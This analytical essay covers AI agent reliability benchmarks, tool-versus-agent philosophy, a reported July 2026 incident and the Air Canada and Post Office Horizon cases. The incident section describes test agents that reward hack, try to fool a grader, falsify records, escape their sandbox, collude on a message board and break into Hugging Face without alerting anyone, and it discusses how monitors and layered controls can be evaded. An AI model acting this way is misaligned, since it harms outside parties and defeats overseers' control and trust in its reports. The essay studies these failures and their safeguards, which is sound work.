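The study found that most agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when a request was reworded. Recent models were better calibrated, but on GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark, they were no better than earlier models at telling which tasks they had failed. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

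Narayanan said in his talk that reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points in about 24 months. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* has since added newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its 15 agents range from 16.7 to 80 per cent in accuracy, but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability. Those two models were no more reliable than their predecessors on the GAIA benchmark.

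This comparison makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so weak agents can start with high consistency scores. The least accurate agent in the tracker, for example, had more consistent outcomes than ten of the other fourteen. A rise near the top of the scale can also matter more than it appears to. An agent that goes from 0.77 to 0.87 has closed over 40 per cent of the distance to a perfect score.

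In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that reliability will keep rising in a straight line, which would bring agents to 100 per cent in three years. They think going from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99 per cent was. That is a reasonable guess, but they present no measurements to support it.

The Princeton researchers have corrected two problems in the study. Their first formula for consistency gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree, an error that four outside readers reported independently. The researchers also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA, in some cases by looking them up on websites that hosted copies. The main finding held after both corrections.

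Neither benchmark tests coding, which is a bigger limitation here. The researchers also used only one set-up for each benchmark, and only 26 tasks from τ-bench because others had errors. A coding agent that can test its own work may be more reliable than these results suggest.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two more properties, recoverability and governability, for agents that act on the outside world. Recoverability is easier in coding because developers keep earlier versions of their code and can usually undo a bad change within minutes. But this doesn't protect everything an agent can reach. For example, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live customer database despite instructions not to.

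### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents on a different scale, the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

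The length refers to how long the task takes a human. An agent with a four-hour horizon may finish such a task in a few minutes.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. For it to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, the tasks therefore have to be less than a tenth as long.

It would be natural to assume that an agent has the same small chance of going wrong in each minute of a task, as a cyclist has some chance of a puncture in each kilometre. With a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes, its chance of completing a task of t minutes would then be

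0.5^(t/289).

The formula predicts 80 per cent success on tasks of about 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR estimated. For a 27-minute task, it predicts 94 per cent success, compared with METR's estimate of 80 per cent. So the model fails at short tasks much more often than a constant failure rate would imply.

One possible explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for the agent. If it nearly always succeeds at some half-hour tasks and nearly always fails at others, its average success rate will be low even for short tasks and will fall slowly as tasks get longer. In that case, a developer would gain more from learning which kinds of task go wrong than from splitting her requests into smaller pieces. But we can't tell from the two horizons alone whether this is the reason.

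METR has since revised its tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, compared with 60 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May, reached at least 16 hours.

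METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it described its latest figures as not robust. A test needs tasks that the best models often fail, and METR has too few long ones left. "At least 16 hours" is therefore not a precise measurement. A model with that horizon would fail half its attempts at two days' work, so it can't be relied on to do such work unsupervised.

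The horizons give some reason to doubt that reliability has stalled. The UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that METR's 80 per cent horizon, the length of task that agents complete four times out of five, was doubling about every four months. Agents are therefore becoming more dependable, even if they remain inconsistent on the hardest tasks they can do. The Princeton scores can fail to reflect this kind of progress because they come from a fixed set of tasks.

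### Can an agent be general, automated and trusted with high stakes?

Narayanan says that an agent can for now be any two of general-purpose, high-stakes and automated, but not all three. A developer who checks each change to a payment system uses a general-purpose agent for high-stakes work, but she hasn't automated it. If she lets the same agent build a quiz for a birthday party on its own, the work is automated but the stakes are low. The retinal screening program IDx-DR gives a result about a serious disease without a doctor reading the images, but it does nothing else.

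Narayanan must mean that combining all three does not yet work well enough to be worth the risk. Taken literally, the claim is false, because nothing prevents a company from combining them. He mentions firms that rushed to automate their processes and are now discovering the problems this causes, such as an agent deleting production data.

If an agent makes 1,000 unsupervised changes a week, about 10 of them will be wrong at 99 per cent accuracy. At 99.9 per cent, about one a week will be wrong, and at 99.999 per cent, about one every two years. Rabanser and colleagues think that high-stakes work without supervision needs accuracy between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it.

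A buyer would also have trouble checking whether an agent's error rate was below 1 in 100,000. As a rule of thumb, that would take about 300,000 trials without a mistake, and a new version of the model would be released long before most companies had finished.

The software company that He and colleagues studied is a harder case for Narayanan. Its agents were general-purpose, and other businesses depended on its product. By April 2026, about 90 per cent of its pull requests were labelled as AI-written, and 32 per cent had no human reviewer. At least a fifth were therefore both, yet the company saw no sudden drop in quality.

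This does not quite refute him. The figures count only reviewers other than the author, so the developer who gave the agent its task may have read every line. The company could also undo most bad changes easily, which lowers the stakes. But if people call the stakes low whenever automation turns out well, no evidence could count against the claim. It would be better to define high stakes beforehand as cases where a mistake would do serious harm and nobody could undo it.

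On that definition, the claim seems right as a rule for buyers today, though Narayanan is more confident than the evidence justifies. The evidence consists of individual accidents, with no count of how many similar agents worked well, and two benchmarks that don't cover coding. The definition also suggests remedies besides hiring more reviewers, such as giving the agent a copy of the database to work on, keeping backups it can't reach, and releasing each change to 1 per cent of customers first.

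### Does anybody wield a coding agent?

Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, thinks "tool" is the wrong word for these systems however reliable they become. He published *"AI" is Not a Tool* on 11 October 2026, and Huahai (2026), another programmer, answered the next day in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*. According to Huahai, Hickey argues that language models are automation because nobody can wield them, that using them lacks the intention, feedback, direction and expertise that go into using a tool, and that people who hand over their work lose chances to learn.

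This leaves out the user's contact with the work. A carpenter using a chisel feels the wood resist and changes the angle of the blade as she cuts, but someone who types a request and waits for a finished program gets no such feedback along the way.

Huahai accepts the worry about learning but rejects the conclusion. A programmer can ask a model to explain unfamiliar code, compare the explanation with the source, test a proposed change, reject it and ask for a better one. She has a purpose, gets feedback and needs expertise to know when the answer is wrong. Huahai also points out that compilers and spreadsheets do a lot without anyone guiding each step, and programmers still call them tools.

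Huahai treats unpredictability as a flaw in a tool rather than proof that something isn't one. The same reply works against a comparison Brett Codes makes in *AI is not “just a tool”* (2026). He says he would consider his power drill defective if it sometimes turned the wrong way by mistake, and would stop using it if he could not fix it. That may be a good reason not to use a coding agent, but a defective drill is still a tool. He concedes in a footnote that something probabilistic can still be a tool.

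The comparison with compilers is weaker. A compiler follows the rules of a programming language, so a programmer who knows the language can say what her program will do. A request in English leaves much more open. Someone who asks an agent to let customers cancel a booking may not have said whether to delete the customer's payment history too. The agent has to either delete it or keep it, and if nobody reads the code change, no person has made that decision.

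So Hickey is right about some uses and wrong about others. Huahai similarly distinguishes skilled use from delegation "without adequate understanding or oversight". One developer could do both with the same agent in an afternoon. But even pure automation would not refute the instrumental view, which requires people to set the ends but not to guide every step. Autor and Manyika count a dishwasher as a tool, though it is automatic. The payment history is a more serious problem for the view than the lack of a chisel's feedback, because in that case the agent decided part of what the software is for.

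Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in *Science* of about 160,000 developers and more than 30 million Python contributions. Less experienced programmers used AI the most, but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. This supports Huahai's view that using an agent takes skill, though the study's figures on AI use stop at the end of 2024, when coding agents were much less capable.

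He and colleagues found no significant difference in gains between junior and senior engineers. Gains were larger among developers who had used AI longer and more heavily. Practice may have made them better at using it, which would suggest that working with an agent takes skill. But the models also improved during those months, and productive developers may use AI more. The researchers could not fully separate these explanations.

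## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: systems that choose their own means

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack the company, and their instructions ruled out doing so. By contrast, a coding agent that deletes a customer's payment history may only be filling a gap in its instructions.

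A crane does harm when a part breaks or someone misuses it. These agents had not broken down, and no user had told them to attack Hugging Face. On the instrumental view, a system can carry out the steps on its own as long as people set the goals, but it is hard to say whose goal this attack served.

### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI said in its August 2026 technical report that it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most its models could do. It intended the agents to be cut off from the internet and from one another.

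Some of the tasks were probably impossible; according to the report, no model has ever solved 198 of them. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another in an internal service they all used. Over the next few days they reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

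Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

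Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and connected it to the break-in the next day. The damage was limited. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, which appeared to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test.

### What the agents were after

An early account in Fortune (2026) said that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task, by looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The investigation supports a stranger story. (Words such as "believed" below describe what the agents wrote and did, and leave open what, if anything, lay behind it.)

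Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they believed an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. So they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and some hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

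Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it as a reason for joining, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives are hard to separate, since a record of an earlier attempt could help with both.

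As far as the investigators could tell, the check the agents were trying to defeat did not exist. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read the records, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One noted this, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). But these concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

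The findings about motives are less certain than the counts of agents and messages. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, analyse most of it. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. The investigators did not have time to check its list of motives in detail.

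### Warnings before, incidents after

According to OpenAI, the behaviour had appeared by 12 May, well before the July attack, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had seen signs of it.

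On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity brought down the internal service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, wiped the messages and restarted the tests on 7 July. New agents had built another board by the following evening.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first state lawsuit over the attacks. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had made 27 incidents public but told investigators of more than 80 in which it lost control of its agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the claims.

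One of the alleged incidents took place on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent in a training run got out of its enclosure and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until people stepped in.

### A badly specified tool with too much access

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that talk of rogue AI obscures a simple point, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI has written of agents that "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The two statements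 are compatible, because a company can foresee that something will go wrong without anyone choosing how.

A good deal of evidence supports the state's reading. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists four conditions that invite this kind of cheating: the task is very hard or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agents have broad capabilities, and harm to others does not affect the score. The July tests met all four, although the agents wrongly believed their method would also be scored.

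Training also contributed to the problem. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's report describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common during the training that led to the July models.

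In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that its customers' coding agents have. Their tendency to break into outside systems fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level, which suggests that the original set-up was a large part of the cause.

OpenAI had badly specified the agents' training, but not their instructions. The instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that it would fail if it did anything else. The agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. Their training had rewarded breaking such rules.

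"Too much access" is also only half right. OpenAI gave the agents a shared service that they could misuse, but they obtained access to the internet and to Hugging Face themselves. OpenAI could have expected cheating, and perhaps even trouble at Hugging Face, where an agent had used somebody else's login in May. Someone who puts a crane on soft ground can work out where it might fall, but OpenAI could hardly have predicted that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face to learn about a check that did not exist.

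### An agent with goals of its own

In philosophy, functionalism defines a mental state by what it does. On this view, a system has a goal if it represents how things are, has a state that specifies how they should be, and acts to make them that way. Saying that the agents had goals in this sense need not imply that they felt or wanted anything.

That standard is easy to meet. Köhler (2020) argues in *Instrumental Robots* that even AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, probably meets it, because the program represents the board position, has the goal of winning, and picks moves accordingly. So calling the July agents goal-directed is not very informative, and we learn more by asking which goal best predicts what they did.

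The goal "get a passing score" predicts the agents' behavior much better than "solve the task as instructed". An agent with the second goal would have given up on an impossible task or reported it. The first goal explains why agents that already had the correct flag kept working, and why they tried to falsify the records of their actions but made little effort to change their written reasoning, which a suspicious human could also have read. The agents also switched methods whenever something blocked them, which is good evidence that they had a goal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) similarly describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

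Even that goal does not explain why some agents ended their own runs early. They gave up any chance of passing because the experiment would give the others useful information. Most of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances, but one with a very large remaining budget hesitated and then agreed after others pressed it. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in certain settings, and the habit seems to have carried over.

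In a post from Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot. A reader of the post suggested that the system just tries very hard to finish the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator help it do so. This simpler explanation fits most of the behaviour, though not the sacrifices. It also conflicts less than it seems to with saying that the system has goals, because on a functional account, trying very hard and switching methods when blocked is much of what it means to have a goal.

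The evidence does not support a stronger claim. Training had shaped the agents' aims, which concerned a test, and the investigators saw no sign of a plan that extended beyond the test. They found only weak and rare attempts to hide anything from people. An agent's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what causes its behaviour, so predictions of what it will do deserve more weight than its own explanation.

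### An agent used as an instrument

Even if the agents had goals, people may still have been using them as tools. Philosophers have debated this mostly in relation to self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that such systems have "supervised agency", meaning that they pursue a goal under certain rules while someone can stop them or take over. He saw this as the person and the system acting together, and compared it to an adult robbing a bank with a child. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible.

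Köhler agrees about who is responsible but not about why. Acting together requires a shared intention. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, this means that each party intends that the two of them do something, their plans fit together, and both know all this. A passenger intends to get home by using a self-driving car, and the car does its job without intending that the two of them go home together. Köhler therefore thinks the passenger is using an agent as an instrument, much as the police use dogs.

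People already have rules for this. A trainer who sells a guard dog must train it well enough for the job, make sure the buyer can control it, and warn of the risks. A handler must keep it from hurting bystanders. Köhler sees no moral difference between a dog and an unpredictable machine if each has a 5 per cent chance of injuring a passer-by. Unpredictability does not excuse the user either. If nobody can tell what an armed robot will do, sending it into battle is reckless, and whoever sends it is responsible for the result.

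By this reasoning, OpenAI is responsible for what the agents did in July, because it trained them, chose the test, removed safeguards and restarted the runs after a serious warning. Its legal obligations are a separate question.

The account fits less well in another respect, because Köhler assumes that AI systems are supervised, and for most of the attack nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. The company is still responsible, just as a handler is responsible for leaving a dangerous dog unattended. But OpenAI had no effective control over the agents, whereas people who are answerable for a tool usually control it too.

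The way the agents worked together also looks more like Bratman's shared intention than like a passenger's relation to a car. They divided the work, adjusted their plans to fit one another's, and used agreed signals to hold or veto an action. Nyholm's idea of acting together may be useful for describing groups of machines, even if it is wrong about people and machines. Unlike a dog handler, a person in charge of many agents may have to worry that one of them will organise the rest.

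Köhler's reading is therefore the best guide to who should be held responsible for what such a system does. But a company that adopts only that reading could accept full responsibility for its agents and still be surprised by them, because the functional reading is the better guide to what they may do next.

### Build tools instead of agents?

If agents cause this kind of trouble, one remedy is to build systems that only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of superintelligent AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. In his terms, an agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then performs it, while a "tool AI" does the same calculation but shows people the result,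 with the likely consequences and the alternatives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that people may be unable to judge a plan from a system much more capable than they are. As with the lawyer and the memo, advice saves effort only if checking it is easier than working it out oneself.

The writer Gwern Branwen raised a different objection in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argued that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. First, a system that has to wait for a person to approve each step is slower and more expensive than one that acts on its own, so businesses will remove the person. Second, agents will be more capable, because a system that can decide what to look up, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a problem will give better answers than one that can't.

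In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to get the benefits without a single powerful agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job with limited time and resources. One might design a part, another might test the design, and a third might look for faults in the work of both. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including improving AI, but no single system would have wide-ranging goals. He also thought people could prevent the systems from colluding, for example by making them different from one another and restricting how they communicate.

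In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would form theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would give estimates of uncertainty. The researchers suggested using it for research and as a guard that would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action was to cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high.

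### Which predictions held up

Karnofsky was right that useful tools would come first. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 mostly answered questions and left the rest to the user. But companies soon connected the same kind of model to software that let it act, and coding agents now do most of the steps between a request and a finished code change.

That is largely what Gwern predicted. Companies pay for agents because they need less human attention, and developers train models to keep working on their own. This persistence made the agents both more useful and more dangerous. OpenAI's report calls the ability to work persistently for long periods crucial for complex tasks, but also says that the longer an agent worked on an ExploitGym task, the more likely it was to join the message board.

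He was less right about the field as a whole. Weather models and programs that read mammograms have improved enormously while remaining tools in Karnofsky's sense, because people want predictions from them. Agents do better mainly where people value the action itself, or where finding an answer takes a long search.

Drexler's record is mixed. Many specialised services exist, but a few general-purpose models now do many jobs that he might have expected separate systems to do. Each agent in the July attack had a single task and a fixed budget, much like one of his services, but these limits did not keep its actions within the task. However, nearly all the agents ran on the same model and they found a way to communicate, so his conditions for preventing collusion were not met. The attack is a reason to take those conditions seriously, and it shows that specifying isolation in a design is not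 enough to meet them.

It is too early to judge Scientist AI. The closest example in the July case is a reviewing model that OpenAI recommends to customers, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen. In preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried. This is encouraging for the idea of a guard, but the reviewer is an ordinary language model, whereas Bengio and colleagues want a guard built without goals. Gwern's argument also applies to their proposal, because a company could turn a very good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would bring in the most money and carrying out the answer.

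### Why a past error rate is a poor guide

The past errors of a calculator or a weather model help predict its future errors as long as future cases resemble past ones. Which errors an agent makes, and how often, also depends on what it stands to gain, what it can access, and what situation it thinks it is in.

Incentives are the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose an agent breaks a serious rule in 0.1 per cent of the tasks it can do and 5 per cent of the tasks it can't. On a test where 1 per cent of tasks are impossible, it breaks a serious rule about 0.15 per cent of the time. If 22 per cent of a customer's tasks are impossible, the same agent breaks one nearly 1.2 per cent of the time, about eight times as often.

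The real difference in July was larger. Unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Anyone testing the agents only on problems with solutions would have seen very little of this behaviour.

Access matters because an agent that can't reach anything outside its sandbox can't harm outsiders, so its perfect record is no evidence of how it would behave if it could reach them.

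A system may also behave differently when it detects a test. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Engineers chose that behaviour, so it was fraud by people using a tool. A model could acquire similar behaviour without anyone choosing it, if its training rewarded good behaviour only where a check was likely. The July agents knew they were taking a test and misbehaved anyway, which suggests that the tests may overstate how often a released model would do the same. But the agents' plans depended on what they thought the scorer could see.

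This makes the evidence less dependable. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 records, about 7 per cent of those they examined, in which agents had falsified the result of an action. All the cases they noticed were small trials, but they could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones. OpenAI says in its report that no such attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors use different records from those the investigators read.

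Finally, the error rate of one agent is little help in predicting how a thousand will behave when they can communicate. If each of 1,000 agents independently had a 2 per cent chance of attacking someone, we would expect about 20 attackers. On 11 July, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed a way in. These errors were correlated in a new way. The agents shared a weakness, as two copies of a mammogram program might, but they also passed the error to each other.

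The reliability measures for coding agents cover some of this, because they count broken rules separately from failed tasks. They would have to include impossible tasks, tempting shortcuts and groups of agents to cover the rest.

### Permissions, audits and fail-safes

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay that controlling AI requires neither a perfectly well-behaved model nor a person watching every step. Engineers can borrow methods from computer security and from the safety of other dangerous systems, and these don't depend on predicting what an agent will do. They can give each system only the permissions it needs, audit and monitor what it does, and add fail-safes that limit the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to keep a system away from anything critical until it has proved reliable where less is at stake.

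The July attack supports them. OpenAI had not limited permissions well, since many agents could write to the same service. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised the alarm, but staff decided not to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A crane company that ignored its load indicator could not blame the crane for an accident. The experiments with customers' settings also suggest that fairly ordinary precautions make a big difference.

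The strongest objection to their answer is that these controls have to withstand systems that look for weaknesses in them. A crane's limiter may wear out, but the crane does not try to switch it off. A control that stopped last year's model may not stop this year's, and nobody can look up its failure rate.

Suppose a control blocks 99.9 per cent of attempts to get past it. That is excellent protection against a single attempt, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 per cent. Agents can make thousands of attempts in a few days, and once an attempt works, other agents can copy it.

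OpenAI's report recommends several independent controls, on the grounds that agents would then have to get past all of them at once. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of getting past each of three controls, a single attempt at all three would succeed one time in a billion. But if the agent can get past the first control and keep what it has gained while it works on the next, it needs only about 1,000 attempts for each, or 3,000 in total. The extra controls are far more effective if something stops the agent as soon as it gets past the first.

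The fail-safe has to be automatic. If California's account of 20 September is right, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent within minutes, but the run continued for two hours. In July, the board went from its first message to more than 50 participants within a few hours.

Audits also have limits. The investigation by METR and Redwood did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine such root causes, which could take weeks or months. By then a company may be testing another model. Auditors who need AI to read the records, as these did, also rely on a system much like the one they are auditing.

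The attack also happened at a stage that Narayanan and Kapoor largely pass over. They think the risks of AI arise mainly in deployment, where people can decide step by step how much to entrust to it. The model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to deploy, and it was undergoing the kind of test that is supposed to come before a system is trusted with anything important. Their methods still apply at that stage, but a laboratory that wants to know how dangerous a model could be has a reason to remove the safeguards first, as OpenAI did. The laboratory then relies almost entirely on the test environment to contain the model, when it knows least about the model's ability to break out.

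## The Air Canada chatbot and the Post Office's Horizon system: who answers for errors

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the chatbot's answer, people who had already travelled could still claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

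Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied for a refund, which Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, and won.

### Why the airline lost

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

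In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a company is responsible for everything on its website.

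Treating the chatbot as the airline's instrument made its wrong advice Air Canada's own statement to a customer, which settled most of the case. Rivers also found it reasonable for the customer to rely on the advice. The airline had not explained why its policy page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. Unlike lawyers, who must check the cases they cite, an airline's customers have no duty to check its fares.

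Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. He made two ten-dollar errors when adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour. The tickets cost $1,640.36 and would have cost $969.48 at the reduced rate, so the damages should have been $670.88.

If the airline's argument had succeeded, Moffatt could have claimed only against a program that owns nothing. But the tribunal did not need to call the chatbot a tool to avoid that result. Employers are generally liable for mistakes their employees make at work, so Air Canada would probably have lost even if the chatbot had counted as an employee.

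The decision is a modest precedent. A lawyer's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024), describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The law academic Steve Hedley, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Nobody established what kind of chatbot Air Canada had. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have given scripted answers.

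The finding of carelessness also rested on little evidence. Air Canada offered no evidence about how it had tested the chatbot, and Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care. Another airline that could show months of testing and one wrong answer in 10,000 might persuade a tribunal that it had been careful. Its customer would then lose the case despite having received equally wrong advice.

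### Money that was never missing

In Moffatt's case, the company that ran the system paid for the system's error. The British Post Office for years made other people pay for the errors of Horizon, an accounting system that it began installing in its branches in 1999. Horizon, built by the technology company Fujitsu, contains no AI, and programmers wrote its rules.

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local post offices. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money the branch should have. If the sub-postmaster counted less than that, the difference was a shortfall, and the Post Office usually demanded that the sub-postmaster pay it.

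A fault that came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington, in Scotland, shows how a shortfall could appear with no money missing. A sub-postmaster recorded a transfer of £8,000 to another branch that she ran. The screen did not clear when she confirmed it, so she kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded another £8,000 each time. After four presses in all, the receiving branch's accounts showed £32,000 but it held only £8,000, a shortfall of £24,000.

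Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Sub-postmasters who suspected the software had no access to its error records, and the shortfall was often their only evidence. Many paid the shortfall from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so they could open their branches the next day, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

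The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. Other counts differ, partly because not all prosecutions end in conviction and the Post Office was not the only prosecutor. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, puts the number wrongly prosecuted at about 1,000. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

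### The presumption that computers work

Until its repeal took effect in 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party who wanted to use a computer's records in an English criminal trial to show that the computer had been operating properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping the requirement. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that the Post Office took part in the Law Commission's consultation.

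Without section 69, courts fell back on an older presumption that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, notes that the Law Commission expressly counted computers as mechanical instruments.

The presumption can be rebutted. The Expert Witness Institute (EWI) explains that a defendant who shows that the software may have been faulty shifts the burden of proof back to the party relying on it. But the evidence needed to show this is usually inside the system. A member of the House of Lords argues in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* that the burden therefore falls on the people least able to meet it.

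A rule of this kind makes some sense for scales, because their faults are fairly simple and anyone can test them with a known weight. Horizon was far too complicated for a comparable test, and its faults could depend on a rare sequence of key presses.

The presumption can also lead courts to consider the wrong probability. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts 12 times a year, and that the software invents a large shortfall once in every 10,000 accounts. It is right 99.99 per cent of the time but still creates 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 24, a third of the people with large shortfalls are innocent. An expert could truthfully tell a court that the system almost always works, and a jury might take that as near-certain proof of guilt.

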